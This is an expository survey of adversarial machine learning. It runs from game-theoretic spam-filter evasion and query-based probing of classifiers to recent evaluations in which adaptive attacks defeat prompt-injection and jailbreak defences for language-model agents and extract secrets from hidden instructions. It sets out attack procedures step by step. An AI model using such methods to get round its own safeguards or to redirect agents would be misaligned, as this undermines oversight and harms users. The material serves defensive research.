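Dalvi and colleagues explicitly left open whether a general equilibrium exists in this game, although Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, write that both players use Nash equilibrium strategies. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, correctly describe a game in which each player moves once. They also cover later models that compute equilibria or have one side commit first.

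### How the defence depends on the spammer's plan

The results in the table depend on strong assumptions. Each player knows the other's gains and costs, the spammer knows the score of every word, and nobody has tampered with the training mail. The spammer believes he is facing an ordinary filter, and the adversary-aware filter is designed for a spammer who uses the lowest-cost disguise that would fool an ordinary one. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that players would seldom know each other's costs, but thought each could usually make a rough guess.

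It is riskier to assume that the spammer will choose the shortest disguise that works. Suppose that in the example he also adds the fourth word, "attached", which he does not need but which fits within his budget of 20. The ordinary score falls to 0.1, and it would stay at or below 1.4 if he removed any one of the added words. A shorter disguise would therefore always work, so the eight-word message is not the shortest disguise for any original. The adversary-aware filter then treats the message as undisguised, scores it as the ordinary filter would and delivers it.

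The spammer can also get through by sending the original four-word message undisguised. The formula above gives this a probability of zero, because it is based on a spammer who would have disguised the message, so the adversary-aware filter delivers it. Running the ordinary filter alongside would stop the message but would also bring back its false positives.

The experiments did not include a spammer who added superfluous words or sent blatant spam unaltered. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that real adversaries often act suboptimally, and left suboptimal play and incomplete information as problems for later work. They also expected filters to always need regular human intervention, for example to add new features between rounds.

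### Finding a disguise by probing

Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter's scores. Their attacker knows which features the filter uses and what it costs him to change each one. He starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and he can query the filter, for instance by mailing test messages to an account he has opened with the email provider. He succeeds if he finds a message that gets through at no more than a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost. The attack counts as efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which includes the number of features.

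For a linear classifier with features that can take any numerical value, the attack works as follows:

1. Start with the blocked input and change its features one at a time to match the delivered one. At some point the label flips, which identifies a feature that matters.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the input is almost exactly on the boundary between the two labels.
3. From there, change each of the other features separately and measure how far it has to move to flip the label. This gives its weight relative to the first.
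4. Return to the input the attacker really wants to send, and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost until the input gets through.

With enough queries, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as he likes. He needs to change only one feature because the score is a sum, so any other change that lowered it by the same amount would have a higher cost.

Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder for the attacker because he cannot adjust them gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But the attacker does not need to know this for every feature. If all changes cost the same, he can start with a message that gets through, undo every change it doesn't need, and then look for pairs of changes that a single different change could replace.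 When no such improvement remains, his message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If fewer than half as many changes were enough, the most useful of them would do more than the two least useful ones in his current message, so he could still make a replacement.

Lowd and Meek tested a version of this method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, a method that sets the word weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. In more than half of the successful runs, the attacker altered the message at most 17 per cent more than necessary, and the excess was never more than 50 per cent. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker tried, and the worst case took about 6.5 million. At one cent per test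 message, the median attacks would cost between $90 and $2,610. Dasgupta and Collins cite "a few thousand queries", which is too low. The attack failed in 16 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 per cent against maximum entropy, because the attacker never found a first feature that flipped the label.

That is a lot of effort for one spam message, but the attacker can reuse what he learns. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for lists of words that would disguise many messages. With test queries, an attacker could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 30 words. Without queries, he needed up to about 150 words, chosen because they were common in public sources such as news articles and rare in spam. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, since many spammers were already using them as padding.

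The maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, at the same false-positive rate. But an attacker who could query the filters had to change a median of only 10 to 12 words to get spam past it, compared with 23 to 34 for naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter gave some words very large weights, which probably made it more accurate but also gave the attacker more powerful words to add. A developer who compared the two filters on a fixed test set would have chosen the one that was easier to evade.

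### Beyond linear filters

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to any classifier for which either the blocked inputs or the delivered ones form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These classifiers include linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that flag everything outside a sphere around normal behaviour.

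Suppose the blocked region is convex and the cost of a disguise is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The inputs that cost at most C then form a diamond-like shape around the input the attacker wants to send. The shape has two corners for each feature, where only that feature has changed, and the attacker tests these corners on the filter. If the filter blocks them all, convexity guarantees that it blocks everything between them, so no disguise costs C or less. If it delivers one, the attacker has a disguise that costs C. Either result narrows the range of possible minimum costs, and he can repeat the test with a new C. With 1,000 features and a minimum cost known only to within a factor of 1,000, seven rounds bring him within 10 per cent of the minimum, using at most 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also found a faster version, and proved that in the worst case every method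 needs at least as many queries as there are features.

Evading a filter can be far easier than copying it, because the attacker never has to map the region's whole boundary, which can take a number of queries exponential in D. The difficulty also depends on how the attacker measures the distance between his disguise and the input he wants, which he tries to keep small. If he uses straight-line distance instead of a sum over features, even finding a disguise near the minimum distance can take exponentially many queries. When the delivered region is the convex one, the researchers' best method needed a number of queries that grows roughly with D⁵, which is polynomial but impractical at 1,000 features.

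All these results count queries but don't account for whether anyone notices them. *Classifier Evasion*, a separate position paper by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, treats queries as a second burden on the attacker, because large numbers of them use resources and arouse suspicion. Attackers can spread queries over many accounts or send them slowly, but both take extra effort.

The proofs also assume that the filter always gives the same answer to the same input. If its answers are partly random, the attacker learns less from each query, but Nelson and colleagues did not know whether randomness provably increases the number of queries needed. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports a later analysis in which the defender's best policy was usually either to choose uniformly at random among classifiers, regardless of their accuracy, or not to randomise at all.

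A filter that retrains on the mail it receives would also violate the assumption, since the boundary could move while the attacker was searching for it. But retraining exposes the filter to poisoning. If the operator labels all the attacker's queries as spam, including those that resemble legitimate mail, the filter may stop the attack but start blocking legitimate messages.

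## How the order of moves, the attacker's goal and secrecy change the game

In Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, the spammer knew the filter, moved after it and would accept any disguise that still carried his advertisement. Other attackers know less, have to act before they see the defence, or need the system to make one particular error, and each of these differences can change the defender's best choice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lists what a model of such a contest has to specify: what the attacker wants, what he knows, what he may change, who moves first and whether play repeats.

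### What the attacker may do, and when

Attackers differ in their aims, their knowledge and the limits on the inputs they can send. Gilmer and colleagues sorted these limits into five kinds, from strictest to loosest.

| Limit on the attacker's input | Example |
|---|---|
| Must look identical to an input he was given | No convincing case found |
| Must keep the content of an input he was given | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
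| Must look ordinary to people | A banned visitor in disguise, with guards at the entrance |
| Must carry certain content or do a certain job | Spam, malware |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The person streaming the boxing match can crop the picture or add a wide border, because the viewers are on his side and put up with it.

The order of moves determines what each side can learn from the other. If the attacker must choose a method before the defender builds a model, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. If the model comes first, the attacker can tailor inputs to it, and the defender has no fixed set of attacks to learn from. Researchers proposed several detectors that recognised altered images by their unusual statistics. Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them with images designed to fool the detector as well as the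 classifier. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules about who moves first might have prevented this cycle.

The order of moves depends on what the attacker can observe as well as on when each side acts. If a defender installs a filter months before an attack but the attacker cannot observe it, the two sides are in effect choosing at the same time. Rios Insua and colleagues model black-box attacks this way. Repetition also changes the game, because a spam filter can use yesterday's spam to help detect today's.

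### The stop sign

Research on image attacks usually assumed that the attacker was given a random image and could change its pixels by no more than a small amount, ε, often too little for people to notice. Goodfellow later criticised these rules. In a small demonstration by Rios Insua and colleagues, such changes lowered a digit recogniser's accuracy from 99 to 62 per cent. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used these rules, and argued that few real attackers would follow them.

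The most common motivating example was a stop sign altered to make self-driving cars miss it. An attacker who wants a crash doesn't need to be subtle. He can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, while a subtle alteration takes skill and may not work on a real car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers have to make self-driving cars safe at junctions with missing signs anyway.

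Some of these defences could make a system less secure. Many raised the error rate on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who sends unaltered images until one fails. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. They altered only the background of each image, with no limit on the size of the change. The digits stayed legible, but the defended model got every one wrong. Drawing a line across the image in a random direction also caused an error, after a median of six queries.

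The case for research on small changes is that it tests models in the worst case. If no change within the limit can alter a model's answer, the attacker's identity and goal do not matter. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of its argument for a related reason. He thought the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. Errors computed from a model's parameters are easy to find, even if they are a tiny share of all possible images. He proposed weighing ordinary accuracy against robustness by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison, a robust model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

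This defence of the research is sound, but it applies only within the chosen limit. A car that withstands every small change to a sign's pixels can still miss a sign with a bag over it. Even within the limit, the usual score is an average over random starting images, so it does not guarantee the right answer on any given image. Goodfellow and two colleagues originally intended the small-change rules as a toy problem and hoped that solutions would carry over to other attacks, but by 2018 the solutions did not seem to do so.

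### Training against the worst allowed change

The standard defence under these rules is minimax training, in which the defender minimises the loss that the attacker maximises. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes the problem as

min_θ Σ_i max_{δ: c(δ) ≤ ε} ℓ(f(x_i + δ; θ), y_i).

Here x_i is a training input, y_i its correct label, f the model, θ the model's parameters, and ℓ the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. The attacker adds a change δ, whose cost c(δ) must not exceed ε. In practice, developers search for the most damaging change to each input with the model fixed, then adjust the model to do better on the changed inputs, and repeat.

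For a linear classifier, the attacker's best move can be calculated exactly. Suppose the classifier has three features with weights 3, −2 and 1, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. Lowering the first and third features and raising the second by the full amount reduces the score by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6, the most the attacker can achieve. The attacker therefore can't change the classification of any input whose score exceeds the threshold by more than 0.6. Training against this attacker discourages large weights, such as those that made the more accurate of Lowd and Meek's two spam filters easier to evade.

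Minimax training treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. This reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs, because the defender prepares for every error the attacker could cause. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, measured the reduction on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with ordinary training labelled 93.1 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly and none of the attacked ones. Minimax training raised accuracy under attack to 45.5 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 79.8 per cent.

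### When the defender commits first

A Stackelberg game is one in which one player commits first and the other sees the choice and responds. Rios Insua and colleagues describe a version for machine learning that Brückner and Scheffer proposed in 2011. The defender chooses a model d, and the attacker sees it and chooses how to transform the data. If their costs are c_D and c_A, the defender solves

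min_d c_D(d, a*(d)), where a*(d) is the transformation a that minimises c_A(d, a).

The two costs need not be opposite. What a spammer loses by disguising his message, for example, is not a gain for the filter.

Commitment can be valuable when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposite. Suppose a bank can check a payment by hand for $2. An unchecked fraudulent payment costs the bank $10 and earns the fraudster $5, while a caught one costs the fraudster $3 in lost accounts. If the bank always checked, the fraudster would give up and the checks would be wasted, but he would come back if the bank then stopped checking. When neither side can see the other's choice, the Nash equilibrium is for the bank to check 62.5 per cent of the fraudster's payments and for him to cheat on 20 per cent of them. The bank then loses an average of $2 per payment.

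Now suppose the bank commits to checking 63 per cent of payments, and the fraudster can see this rate but not which payments will be checked. Cheating now loses him money on average, so he stops, and the bank's cost falls to $1.26 per payment. In a finite zero-sum game, by contrast, committing to the best probabilities and revealing them neither helps nor hurts a player. Committing to a single fixed choice often does hurt, because the attacker can prepare for it.

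Stackelberg problems are hard to solve for realistic models, because the defender has to work out the attacker's response to every model it considers. Brückner and Scheffer therefore studied only simple classes of problems with analytical solutions. In a later paper with a colleague, they had both sides move at once and found conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium.

### People who pay to look qualified

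Some people change their inputs without meaning to harm the system. A college applicant, for example, may pay for an expensive course to raise a test score and get a place. Hardt and colleagues studied such problems in 2016 as strategic classification. Vorobeychik points out that the mathematics is nearly identical to that of evasion. An applicant whom the classifier would reject looks for a change whose cost is within his limit, c(δ) ≤ ε, and that gets him accepted, f(x + δ) = 1. The main difference is the cost function. Research on strategic classification usually assigns each feature a fixed cost per unit of change and sums these costs, which let Hardt and colleagues work out robust classifiers exactly.

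Suppose passing is worth 1 to an applicant and each extra point on the test costs him 0.1. He will add up to 10 points to his score if that gets him to the bar, and otherwise none. If the college wants everyone whose real score is at least 60 and sets the bar at 60, applicants with real scores from 50 to 59 will also raise their scores enough to get in. The college can correct this by raising the bar to 70, which only applicants with a real score of at least 60 will reach.

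The college now admits the people it wanted, but many of them have to buy points to get in. An applicant with a real score of 65 spends 0.5 to reach 70, and one with a real score of 60 spends the full value of passing. If real scores between 60 and 70 are evenly spread, applicants in that range spend half the value of their places on average. An applicant with a real score of 65 fails if they refuse to buy points or don't know that others do.

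When applicants pay different prices for extra points, no single bar is right for all of them. Someone who pays 0.05 a point can buy 20 points and get over a bar of 70 with a real score of 50, while someone who pays 0.2 can buy only 5 and needs a real score of 65. But if the course teaches the applicant what the college wants him to know, his real score rises too, and the college has no reason to raise the bar.

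In performative prediction, the data depend on the model in use, as they do when fraudsters adapt to a detector. A model is stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. It may still be far from the best choice, because a different model could perform much better on the data that its own use would produce.

Suppose, for example, that the college starts with a bar of 60 and each year moves it to whatever would have worked best on that year's test scores. Suppose also that real scores are evenly spread, that the college later learns who was qualified, and that it counts both kinds of error equally. In the first year, nearly everyone who scores exactly 60 turns out to be unqualified, so the college moves the bar to 61, and the next applicants buy enough points to reach 61. The bar keeps rising until about 65. By then, half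 of the people who score exactly 65 are qualified, so a higher bar would not have worked better on that year's scores. The college stops about 5 points below the bar that would have admitted all the qualified applicants and no one else.

### Defending against plausible goals

A defender who does not know exactly what attackers want may still be able to rule some goals out. Ehrenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic. He gains more from making a car read "stop" as "yield" than from making it read "no left turn" as "right turn only". They write u(y, y′) for the attacker's gain when the model gives an input of class y the label y′, and U for the set of such goals that the defender considers plausible. The defender then solves

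min_f max_{u in U} E[ℓ(y, f(x + δ_u))],

where E is the average over inputs and δ_u is the allowed change that gains the most for an attacker with goal u. If U contains every possible goal, this is minimax training. If it contains only an attacker who gains nothing from any error and so leaves inputs alone, it is ordinary training.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the attackers gained only if the model labelled an animal as a vehicle or a vehicle as an animal. The table shows the percentage of photographs that each version of the network labelled correctly.

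| Training | No attack | Attacker who wants animal–vehicle errors | Attacker who wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against plausible goals | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Against the worst case | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Training for the right kind of attacker raised accuracy by 6 points under attack and by about 5 on unaltered photographs. Training for the wrong kind lowered accuracy under attack by 12 points. On attacked photographs alone, the narrower training is therefore better only if at least about two-thirds of the attacks are of the expected kind. When attackers wanted errors within a category, such as a dog labelled as a cat, the gain under attack was only about 3 points, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell slightly. Worst-case attacks mostly cause errors of this kind anyway, so ruling out the others helps less.

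Vorobeychik had doubted that defending against attackers with their own goals needed a separate method. He argued that maximising error, though only a stand-in for what attackers want, has worked well, and that adversarial training can use any model of the attacker. Ehrenberg and colleagues' method supports the second point, since it is adversarial training with a different attacker in the inner step. However, the 6-point gain is evidence that training against the stand-in produces a weaker defence. All the attackers in these tests could make only small changes to a photograph, so the results do not address Gilmer and colleagues' objection about the stop sign.

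### Choosing a defence at random

A defender with two malware detectors can pick one at random for each file. Suppose an attacker can disguise a file to get past either detector, but not both. If the defender always uses the same detector and the attacker knows which, every attack succeeds. If the defender tosses a coin each time, half the attacks fail. Uneven odds help the attacker, who can prepare for the more likely detector. If the defender uses one detector 80 per cent of the time, 80 per cent of attacks succeed.

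In practice, a disguise that fools one detector often fools the other. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) models this with Δ, the share of inputs on which the two detectors disagree. If the defender uses the first detector with probability p, a targeted attack on it succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)(1 − Δ), and an attack on the second succeeds with probability 1 − pΔ. The attacker chooses the attack more likely to succeed, so the defender does best by setting p = ½, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 1 − Δ/2. This holds even if one detector is much more accurate than the other, because a targeted attacker looks for an input that the chosen detector gets wrong, however rare such inputs are.

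The benefit can be very small. Two detectors can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so if each has an error rate of 2 per cent, Δ is at most 4 per cent and targeted attacks succeed at least 98 per cent of the time. The model assumes that the detectors disagree as often on attacks as on ordinary inputs, which may be too pessimistic if they rely on different features. It also assumes that the attacker has only one attempt. If he can resend the file until it gets through, randomising only raises the average number of attempts he needs in the first example from one to two.

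A defender facing indiscriminate attacks, which affect a broad range of inputs, usually does best not to randomise. In the simplest version of the model, the attack spoils a fixed share of inputs whichever detector is in use, so the defender's choice affects only the rest. Suppose two detectors have ordinary error rates of 2 and 5 per cent and the attack spoils 30 per cent of inputs. Using only the better detector gives a total error rate of 31.4 per cent, while choosing between the two by coin toss gives 32.5 per cent. Randomising can still help if the better detector is much easier to attack, because it can lead the attacker to target the other one. Vorobeychik and Li analysed only choices between two detectors, and noted that real attacks do not fit neatly into the two types.

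Uneven odds can work better for the defender when an attacker can choose how greedy to be. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models an attacker whose reward depends on his behaviour and who incurs a fixed penalty if detected, but keeps the reward. For example, the seller of a malicious app makes money before the app store removes it. If the store used a fixed rule, the seller would choose the most rewarding behaviour that the rule allowed. In equilibrium, the store instead draws a threshold at random and removes apps whose reward is at or above it, so the risk of removal rises with the reward.

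Suppose malicious apps can earn $20, $50 or $80, and removal costs the seller $100 in future earnings. If the store never removes the $20 apps, removes the $50 apps 30 per cent of the time and removes the $80 apps 60 per cent of the time, each kind earns the seller $20 on average, so he has no reason to prefer one.

The seller has to be unpredictable too, or the store would simply remove whatever he was known to sell. Let q be the share of sellers who are attackers, α(v) the probability that an attacker chooses v, P(v) the frequency of v among honest sellers, and c_fa the cost of a false alarm. The store is willing to randomise over v only if removing such apps gains as much as it costs:

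q α(v) c_d = (1 − q) c_fa P(v).

Attackers must therefore choose each of these behaviours in proportion to how common it is among honest sellers. Dritsoula and colleagues note that their model does not fit spam filtering, where a spammer earns nothing from a message the filter stops.

### What secrecy buys

A random choice protects the defender even if the attacker knows the odds, as long as he cannot predict the draw. Keeping the rule itself secret is less reliable. Vorobeychik and Li proved that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently from data, an attacker can learn it efficiently too. The defender runs a learning algorithm on labelled examples to find a good classifier within some family. The attacker can collect inputs labelled by the defender's classifier and run the same algorithm on them. The defender's classifier belongs to the family and fits those labels perfectly, so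 with enough examples the attacker can get as close to it as he likes.

Vorobeychik and Li tested this on Enron Corporation email with two kinds of spam filter, one using naive Bayes and the other a support vector machine. The result held for both, but more strongly for the support vector machine, which was the more effective learning method. A learning algorithm that makes the defender's filter more accurate also gives the attacker a better way to copy it.

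Secrecy still delays the attacker, because he needs many labelled examples and may have to pay for each one. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban a user the first time he uploads a prohibited image, so it is reasonable to assume that he gets few queries. This protection fails if accounts are cheap, if the attacker can get his own copy of the model, or if his attack does not depend on how the model works, as when he knocks over a stop sign to defeat a self-driving car.

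Randomising also makes a defence harder to copy. If the defender uses one detector with probability p and another the rest of the time, and the two disagree on a share Δ of inputs, the attacker's best copy is wrong on a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of inputs. For detectors that disagree on 10 per cent of inputs and are each used half the time, that is 5 per cent. In the Enron tests, this advantage faded as the defender trained on more data, probably because the two detectors became more alike.

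Sometimes secrecy works against the defender. The bank's policy of checking 63 per cent of payments deters only fraudsters who know about it.

### When the defender does not know the game

Exact equilibria are available only for simplified games. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found one for small changes to images. The attacker moves each image straight towards the boundary between two classes. The defender picks one small shift at random from those that protect the most images and adds it to every image. Their proof assumes a zero-sum game with simultaneous moves, a boundary that is straight near every image, and full knowledge of the data distribution. Gilmer and colleagues note that for ordinary neural networks, even measuring robustness to small changes exactly is NP-hard in general.

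Dritsoula and colleagues solved their game by writing it as a table of payoffs for one attacker and one defender, which they say would not be possible with two or more types of strategic attacker. Their players also move only once, so the penalty c_d has to represent everything the attacker might lose later.

The defender may also be wrong about the attacker's payoffs. Suppose a fraudster loses only $1 when caught, instead of the $3 the bank assumed. Cheating is then profitable even if the bank checks 63 per cent of payments, and the bank loses $4.96 per payment instead of $1.26. Rios Insua and colleagues criticise most game-theoretic work on machine learning for assuming that each side knows the other's payoffs, since attackers try to conceal theirs. Standard games of incomplete information relax this assumption but still require both sides to agree on the probabilities of the possible payoffs.

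Rios Insua and colleagues propose adversarial risk analysis instead, in which the defender treats the attacker's choice as an uncertain event and assigns probabilities to it. To find them, the defender draws many possible sets of payoffs and beliefs for the attacker, works out the best attack for each set, and counts how often each attack comes out best. This gives p(a | d), the probability of attack a if the defender chooses d. If ψ(d, a) is the value to the defender of d when the attacker responds with a, the best defence is the d that maximises

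Σ_a p(a | d) ψ(d, a).

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the fraudster would lose only $1. If it checks 63 per cent of payments, its expected cost is 0.7 × $1.26 + 0.3 × $4.96, or $2.37 per payment. Checking 84 per cent would deter him in either case and cost $1.68, so the bank should check more. If it thought the chance was below about 11 per cent, it should check only 63 per cent. The same calculation works if the bank faces two kinds of fraudster and 30 per cent are of the kind with less to lose.

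The analysis becomes harder if the attacker cannot see the defence. The defender then has to estimate what the attacker expects the defender to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information to use, and assign a neutral distribution there. The recommended defence therefore depends partly on judgements the defender may have little evidence for. It also depends on which attacks the defender thought to include. An analyst who considered only subtle alterations to the stop sign would assign no probability to someone knocking it over.

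## Laboratory tests with fixed and adaptive attacks

Game theory predicts that an attacker who can see a defence will adapt to it, but not how much this will gain him against a real system. Researchers measure the gain in the laboratory by attacking the same defence twice. They first use a fixed set of attacks, usually prompts or images published before the defence existed. They then use an adaptive attacker, who revises each attempt after seeing how the defended system responded to the last one. If 2 per cent of the fixed attacks succeed and the adaptive attacker achieves 96 per cent of his goals, the first figure is a poor guide to how the defence would perform against someone trying to beat it.

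A careful test also runs both attacks on the system without the defence. Some models resist a fixed set even without it because their developers trained them on similar attacks, and a low success rate is then weak evidence that the defence helped. Part of the gap between the fixed and adaptive success rates comes from the number of attempts, since a fixed set usually allows one per goal and an adaptive attacker may get hundreds.

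### How image defences failed

Researchers learned this first with image classifiers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recount in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that leading conferences regularly published defences against small changes to images, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, familiar attacks. In 2017, for example, Carlini and Wagner beat ten detectors of altered images. A year later, with Athalye, they described defences that obscured the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Standard attacks follow the gradients, so they failed and the defences looked strong, but attacks that worked around the obstruction could still cause errors.

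These attacks took little effort. A person studied the defence and wrote code that changed the image step by step in whichever direction most increased the model's error. Nobody could find more effective changes by hand. Developers gained little from training on attacked images computed in advance, because their models still failed on new ones. Minimax training made models more robust, but only to the kinds of change used in training.

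Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers tested language models less well than they had tested image models a decade earlier. Text consists of separate words, which an attacker cannot adjust by tiny amounts, so automatic attacks became slow and unreliable. GCG, one of the best known, makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to produce a string of about 20 word fragments. Many researchers instead reused published jailbreaks or ran a generic attack on a small budget.

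### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences. Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording optimised to block known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for attacks.

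The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same actions, the user's request cannot have caused them, so MELON flags the material the model read as containing planted instructions.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the system's responses and used the most promising inputs to propose better ones. The team ran this loop in four ways. The gradient method, tried only on RPO, used the model's parameters to choose which words to replace. In the reinforcement-learning method, a language model made five attempts per session and received its score after each, and its parameters were adjusted to favour whatever had worked. The team also gave it the methods section of the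 paper describing the defence. In the search method, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another graded the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per goal. The fourth method was a contest with more than 500 human participants.

The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded on 98 per cent of harmful requests against RPO and on all of them against Circuit Breakers, and they beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case the team tried. MetaSecAlign had let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of prompt injections, but the search method achieved 96 per cent of its goals against it.

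The results of the search come from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles email, bookings and messages, and an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack was one stock template, and both attack columns show the percentage of planted tasks that the agent carried out. The median number of queries includes only tasks where the search succeeded.

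| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 14 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 58 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |

MELON and PIGuard appear to give complete protection when tested only against the fixed attack. PIGuard also stopped more of the adaptive attacks than any other defence in the table, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still protect the agent if it were tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

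The team reports that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against the two prompting defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent rate was for Spotlighting combined with the MetaSecAlign model, which let through only 5 per cent of the fixed attacks on its own, so most of the resistance came from the model. Adaptive attacks succeeded less often against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. No fixed attack worked on that model even without a defence, while the adaptive search succeeded on 75 per cent of tasks without a defence, 69 per cent with Prompt Sandwiching and 47 per cent with Spotlighting. The researchers expect a larger search budget to raise these three rates.

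Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker but was often unnecessary. On Meta's Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON on 76 per cent of tasks when the attacking model had no information about the defence, and on 95 per cent after the team described it to the model.

### People against the same defences

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks, and contestants beat every challenge. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission, but nobody told them whether a defence was running. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged contestants to keep refining attacks that already worked.

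The contestants and the search method had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. The contestants together succeeded on all 29, and the search succeeded on 69 per cent. The comparison favours the contestants, since up to several hundred of them worked on each combination and the search had one run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

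Few submissions succeeded. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1 per cent of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4 per cent with MELON. Even if each submission has only a 0.4 per cent chance, at least one in 500 independent submissions will succeed about 87 per cent of the time. Rates per submission also depend on how contestants behave. For one Gemini model, the rate rose from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent when the PromptGuard detector was running. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, and the increase could have come from contestants who had already found a working attack and were submitting shorter versions.

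Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences. Where possible, they tested each defence on the benchmark from its original paper, and they chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. The 98 per cent success rate for getting harmful answers past RPO therefore can't be compared with the 71 per cent rate for planting tasks past PIGuard. Even on AgentDojo, the search's results varied a good deal between runs, and the team left out some tasks for Protect AI because its redaction of text made them impossible.

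The 12 defences also do not include systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material. The team left these out because planted text cannot add an action to such a plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit a limited range of tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

### A filter outside the model

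*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, published by Deep, Emmons and colleagues in April 2026, tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's hidden instructions and had a second language model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five best and rewrote them for the next round. A program scored each reply, giving 0.3 points for each secret and smaller amounts for other fragments of the hidden instructions. The researchers counted a defence as broken when a single reply scored at least 0.9, the score for all three secrets.

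| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening of incoming messages | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority of hidden instructions over the user's | 247 |
| Rules at both the start and end of the instructions | 277 |

Scores stayed near zero for a long time before a defence broke, then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, the worst score against the defence in the last row was 0.05, so a tester who stopped there would have thought it almost sound. It broke after about 2,770 attacks, which would cost less than $28 at a cent each. Deep and colleagues report no repeat runs for these defences, so their order in the table may be partly due to chance.

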